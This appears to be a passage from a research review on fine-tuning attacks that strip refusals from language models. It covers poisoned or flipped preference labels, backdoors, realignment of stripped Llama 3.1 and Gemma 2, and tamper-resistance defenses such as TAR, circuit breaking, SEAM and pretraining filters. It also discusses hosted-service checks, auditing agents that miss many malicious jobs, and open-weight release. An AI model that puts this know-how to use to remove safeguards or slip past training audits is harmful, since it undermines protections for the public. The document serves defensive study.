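| Noise-corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

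The noise-corrected loss was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. This is consistent with its formula, which strengthens the effect of flipped labels along with correct ones. The effects of targeted flips do not average out as those of random flips do.

Hard removal worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that it removes. Against the targeted attack, it did slightly worse than no defense because the removed pairs included only 42% of the flipped ones. The penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.289 to 0.130, and combining it with hard removal reduced the distance only slightly further, to 0.118. WDPO did better still, but its results barely change from column to column, even when no labels are flipped. This suggests that it resists bad labels partly by learning less from all labels, which in safety training could produce a model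 that never learns to refuse reliably.

The zeros in the first column apply only if the developer knows there are no flips. When the developer prepared for 48,000 flips but the data was clean, the distance was 0.018 with hard removal and 0.007 with the softer version. The penalty has a larger downside, and in smaller tests on three datasets it did more harm than good when only 5% of labels were flipped. On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the distance at 5% was 0.039 with removal and penalty and 0.015 with ordinary DPO. At 30%, it was 0.071 with removal and penalty and 0.120 with ordinary DPO. These figures measure closeness to the cleanly trained policy, not whether the model refused harmful requests, even on that dataset.

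Choosing $K$ is difficult in practice. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the researchers selected the value that brought the policy closest to the clean policy, but a real developer would not have a clean policy for comparison. The guarantee requires $K$ to be at least as large as the true number of flips, and only 15 of the 36 selected values met that requirement.

Yang and colleagues also tried the method on a small nonlinear model with eight hidden units. With 30% of labels flipped, removal plus the penalty reduced the distance from 0.213 to 0.115, and recalculating the vectors during training reduced it to 0.106. The guarantee does not cover this model or models with billions of parameters. It also does not cover the backdoor attack that needed so few pairs, because adding a trigger changes the prompt as well as the label.

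## Repairing stripped models and making safety harder to remove

Filters and corrected losses protect a developer's own training data, but they can't help a company that wants to use a model whose refusals someone else has already removed. That company has to give the model new safety training, which researchers call realignment. A developer who plans to release a model's weights has to build any lasting protection into the weights before anyone downloads them.

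### Realigning Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 that their six methods had produced. They retrained each version with each of the same methods, for 36 combinations per model. Their main safety dataset had 950 preference pairs covering 19 kinds of harm, and a smaller one had 500 pairs covering 10. The researchers wanted broad coverage because a real defender would not know which data the attacker had used.

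On Llama 3.1, DPO restored the most safety in every version except those stripped by SFT with LoRA or QLoRA. Realignment sometimes made the versions stripped by DPO or IA3 less safe, and the researchers could not explain why. The version stripped by DPO had little damage to repair, since it gave unsafe answers to 41% of the test questions, compared with 35% for the original model. But the version stripped by IA3 gave unsafe answers to 52%, so a lack of damage can't be the whole reason.

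ORPO was the only method that had made Gemma 2 substantially unsafe, and four of the six methods repaired part of that damage. The other versions of Gemma 2 still refused most harmful requests, and realigning them with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe. This may be because a chosen answer in these datasets only has to be safer than the rejected one. LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO train the model to imitate the chosen answers, so a model that already refuses almost every harmful request may be learning from answers worse than its own. DPO, which does not train the model to imitate the chosen answers, did not make these versions less safe.

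DPO also reduced general ability the most. The researchers call the loss slight in the paper's summary, but in the detailed results they call the decline on Llama 3.1 notable. Gemma 2's scores stayed about the same. Other methods could also reduce general ability. When the researchers used SFT with LoRA and the smaller dataset to repair one version of Llama 3.1, its average score fell from 77.5 to 55.8, apparently because it followed instructions less well. The smaller dataset also restored less safety.

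These ability tests probably understate the side effects, since they include no harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Cherednichenko and Klypa found that their DPO models refused too many such requests, while IPO mostly avoided this problem but improved safety only marginally. Their method, Suan, adds a term that keeps the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers near their starting values. It came close to DPO's safety without the extra refusals or the loss of quality, but they tested it on models in ordinary training, not on stripped ones.

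Halloran removed refusals from six models by editing their weights, then tried to repair the models by fine-tuning them on 243,000 ordinary instruction examples, with no dedicated safety data. The models' success at writing prompts that break other models' safeguards fell by 37.5% on average, without a large loss of helpfulness. That figure measures skill at one kind of attack, so it does not show that the models had started refusing again. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, however, training on ordinary examples removed refusals from models that still had them.

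### Why DPO may repair better than it strips

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The data they used to remove safety training paired harmful answers with refusals that all sounded much alike, which gave the imitation methods a clear pattern to copy. The safer answers in safety datasets vary much more. The researchers argue that imitation methods tend to pick up the wording of these answers, while DPO learns the comparison between safer and less safe answers and applies it to new prompts.

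Another of their experiments complicates this explanation. They repaired Llama 3.1 with ORPO on the same pairs that had stripped it, but swapped the labels so that the refusals became the chosen answers. This restored more safety than ORPO did with either safety dataset. Imitation can evidently repair a model well when the answers the model copies are plain refusals. However, these pairs contained the same questions the attacker had used, which a real defender would not have.

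DPO tends to lower the probability of the rejected answer more than it raises the probability of the chosen one, which suggests another explanation. Stripping a model requires making harmful answers likely, while repairing it only requires making them unlikely, because a judge will count a refusal, a change of subject or even gibberish as safe. A method that is better at suppressing answers than at teaching them would therefore be weak at removal and strong at repair. The same tendency might also cause the excess refusals and the loss of ability. Zhang and colleagues did not test this idea, which would require checking what the repaired models write in place of harmful answers.

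### Five rounds of removal and repair

Many people can modify a model on a public platform, one after another. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues stripped and repaired Llama 3.1 five times in a row. They used ORPO for every step, so the experiment provides little evidence about DPO.

With the larger safety dataset, repair kept working, but each repair left the model a little less safe than the previous one had. Each removal also tended to leave it a little less unsafe. General ability declined modestly. With the smaller dataset, the first repair lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds the share settled at about 77%, and neither removal nor repair changed it much.

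The researchers also ran all five rounds with a single set of pairs, swapping the labels each time. This was their closest test to training on reversed pairs. Training in one direction never fully undid training in the other, and the results again drifted toward a stable state. One likely reason is that ORPO includes an imitation term, which swapping the labels does not reverse. DPO has no such term, so the experiment does not contradict the symmetry of its loss.

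Zhang and colleagues suspect that leftovers accumulate because each round trains a new set of LoRA weights on top of the old ones. But a new set of the same size could cancel the old one exactly, so if leftovers do build up, it is because training does not find that solution.

Realignment also protects only the copy that someone retrains. An attacker who wants a stripped model will not realign it, so developers have looked for ways to make safety training harder to remove.

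### Training for tamper resistance

A tamper-resistant model is one whose safeguards survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Tamirisa and colleagues, introduced TAR. During safety training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning run and adjusts the model's weights so that the safeguard would survive it. Circuit breaking instead trains the model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to what they were before, while its activations on ordinary text stay the same. This is meant to disrupt only the processing of harmful requests.

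Claims about how long these defenses last have often failed in later tests, according to a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. Papers that propose a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defenses have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them.

The 21 models that Hossain and colleagues attacked included five published versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses. The undefended model's worst score after an attack was 0.88 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, and a version with an extended form of circuit breaking reached 0.87. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its model was much less capable even before any attack, scoring about 18% on a knowledge test where the undefended model scored about 45%. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, though some came from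 answers in the wrong format.

The researchers then applied seven defenses themselves to three models. Two reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing, and attacks still made those models harmful. Four others left Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 8B about as easy to strip as the undefended versions. TAR lowered the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

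Several of these defenses were meant for a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. They tuned two of the defenses for this test, including Booster, which searches for weights from which harmful training makes little progress. Booster cut the harm score of Qwen 3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered the scores of the Llama models by less. Against a full-strength attack, every tuned version still had a harm score of at least 0.82. Such defenses may be useful when a little harmful data gets into an otherwise ordinary run, but they do not stop someone who controls all the training.

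None of the nine attacks used preference training. Eight were forms of SFT, and one manipulated the model's activations. The omission hardly matters for defenses that SFT already defeats, but it would matter for a defense that withstood these attacks, because Gemma 2 resisted most of Zhang and colleagues' SFT runs but not ORPO.

### Models that lose ability when trained on harmful data

A developer could also accept that attackers will retrain the model, and arrange for the retraining to ruin it. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with a method called SEAM. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the training loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. A small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful data changes the loss on ordinary tasks by about

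$$
-\eta\; g_a \cdot g_b .
$$

If the two gradients point in roughly opposite directions, their product is negative and the loss on ordinary tasks goes up. For example, if the product is −3 and the step size is 0.01, the loss rises by 0.03 in one step. SEAM trains the model to make these gradients oppose each other.

The loss also lowers the probability of harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and damages the model more along the way. A third part of the loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps its other abilities stable. When Wang and colleagues left out the part that opposes the gradients, harmful training no longer reduced the model's abilities, so this part causes the collapse.

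Before any attack, the protected Llama 2 7B was almost as capable as the original, averaging 50.8% on four general tests against 51.6%. It also learned harmless new tasks about as well. The table shows results from a demanding test, in which the harmful training data came from categories absent from SEAM's training data. The harmfulness score is a classifier's average rating of the model's answers.

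| Strength of the attack | Original model: harmfulness | Original model: ability | SEAM model: harmfulness | SEAM model: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 1 (weakest) | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

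The original model became harmful and kept its abilities, while the SEAM model grew less capable until it did little better than guessing. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main series compromised the SEAM model, but by this standard the weakest attack in the table narrowly did.

The main experiments used SFT attacks, either on all the weights or with LoRA. Preference training could behave differently, because SEAM makes only the harmful answer's gradient oppose the gradient of ordinary tasks, and a harmful pair also includes a gradient for the refusal. The paper includes a few attacks adapted to the defense, but leaves more specialized attacks and very large models to future work.

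One of the seven defenses Hossain and colleagues tested, SDD, has a similar aim to SEAM. It is meant to make a model's answers worse when someone trains it on harmful data. They counted only attacks that left most of the model's knowledge intact, an outcome SDD should prevent. On two of the three models, these attacks did nearly as much harm with SDD as without it. The study did not include SEAM, so this doesn't show that SEAM would fail, but SEAM's results need an independent test of the same kind.

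### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

All these defenses try to protect or hide something the model has already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead kept models from learning it. They searched the pretraining data for documents with at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. The strictest version of their filter removed all of these documents, about 8% of the total. Another version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

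They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46% on the standard version of this test by always picking the longest answer, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, but about as well on general knowledge.

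For the main durability test, the researchers trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking and similar methods. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

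O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the biology texts and test questions they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and text supplied in the prompt. Deliberately training on false biology did not help, and often increased the filtered models' knowledge of what the filter was meant to exclude.

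Filtering removes a model's knowledge but not its tendency to comply, which is its main limitation for protecting refusals. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had pretrained with toxic text removed, and found them no more consistently resistant to harmful fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as going along with a request. If so, reversed pairs could remove a filtered model's refusals as easily as any other model's, and the model would then attempt to answer harmful requests but lack the knowledge to do so correctly.

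No experiment here tested that prediction. The filtered models had no chat training, so they had no trained refusals to lose, and the attacks used plain text rather than preference pairs. Still, a few hundred pairs would probably be a poor way to teach a model an entire field it never learned. Against this defense, the information in an attacker's data should matter more than whether the attacker uses SFT or DPO.

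### Checks by hosted fine-tuning services

A company that trains models for customers on its own machines can refuse to deliver the result. Microsoft's documentation describes two checks on its Azure service as of early 2025. The service scans the training data and stops the job if it finds content above a set level of harm. After training, it tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can use it. OpenAI's guide to direct preference optimization describes a similar test, which blocks the model if it falls below the pass mark for any category of harm.

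OpenAI's test is the only safeguard discussed here whose documentation explicitly covers DPO, but the guide gives no figures for how well it works. A customer reported on OpenAI's user forum that SFT on 1,000 examples had gone through. The customer then ran DPO with the same answers as the chosen ones, and OpenAI blocked the resulting model, although the data had passed its check. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that was a false alarm. A DPO run on acceptable-looking data can produce an unsafe model, as *Unintentional Unalignment* showed with pairs in which both answers were refusals.

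*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests a more thorough check. An AI agent was given the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked to rate the risk of the fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. The test set had eight models fine-tuned with known attacks and five fine-tuned with harmless data. Ordinary content moderation had passed the data for all eight attacks.

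The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that correctly raised an alarm. The alarm threshold was set so that about 1% of audits of harmless models raised a false alarm.

| What the agent could use | Malicious models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The data, the models and the standard test | 35.6% |
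| All tools, including tests tailored to the data | 56.2% |

Inspecting the data and the model together worked much better than inspecting either alone, because the agent learned from the data what to look for in the model. More tools did not always help, and one configuration with almost all of them detected only 4.2%.

The 1% false alarm rate is rough because it comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models. Even if it is accurate, it could be too high for a large service. Suppose one job in 1,000 is malicious. Out of 100,000 jobs, the agent would catch about 56 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. Some false alarms would still be worth investigating, because harmless data can weaken a model's refusals and the agent sometimes detected this.

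All 13 models were made with SFT. Egler and colleagues did not try plain reversed pairs, which should be easier to spot than the attacks in this test because anyone reading the data would see refusals marked as the worse answers.

Safety tests of fine-tuned models are noisy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models. Their safety scores often changed substantially with the random seed used in training or the amount of randomness used in generating responses. A provider that tests a model only once, with one setting, can therefore misjudge a model that is close to the pass mark.

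These checks may soon matter less at OpenAI. By mid-2026 the company had closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and was winding it down, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide.

### Whether to release the weights

Most organizations can't afford to train a large model, but open weights let them study, adapt and run one without depending on its developer. O'Brien and colleagues list transparency, research and a wider distribution of power among the benefits of releasing weights. Safety research also relies on open weights. Zhang, Hossain, Wang and their colleagues all needed downloadable models to find out how safeguards fail, and outside researchers could not have run most of these tests through a company's interface.

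The case for caution is that a release can't be undone. O'Brien and colleagues quote the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* on this point: nobody can recall every copy of a model once the public has downloaded it. The developer also can't monitor how people use those copies. If only a refusal prevents a dangerous use, a few dozen examples and an hour or two of computing may be enough to remove that refusal, and none of the defenses Hossain and colleagues tested reliably prevented this.

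Keeping a model's weights private does not remove the risk if customers can fine-tune it. In a policy brief, Stanford HAI (2024) argued that closed models with a fine-tuning service are much closer in risk to open models than to fully closed ones. The comparison is useful but slightly overstated, because a provider can inspect the training, block the result or withdraw a model later. These checks are imperfect, but a developer who has published the weights has no equivalent.

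The effect of withholding a model also depends on what else people can download. Hossain and colleagues point out that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months. Supporters of release can argue that withholding one model makes little difference if a comparable one is already available. But the short gap also means that abilities closed developers guard with filters and monitoring may soon be available without either. Hossain and colleagues also note that leading developers of closed models have warned that their models may be nearing dangerous levels of capability.

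The strength of each case therefore depends on the model. If a model knows little that would help someone cause serious harm, or if comparable open models already know as much, losing its refusals adds little danger and release is easier to defend. If a model would be the first open one to offer real help with something like a biological weapon, its developer should assume that someone will strip the refusals within days of release. The developer would then have to remove the knowledge beforehand, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do, or keep the weights private.
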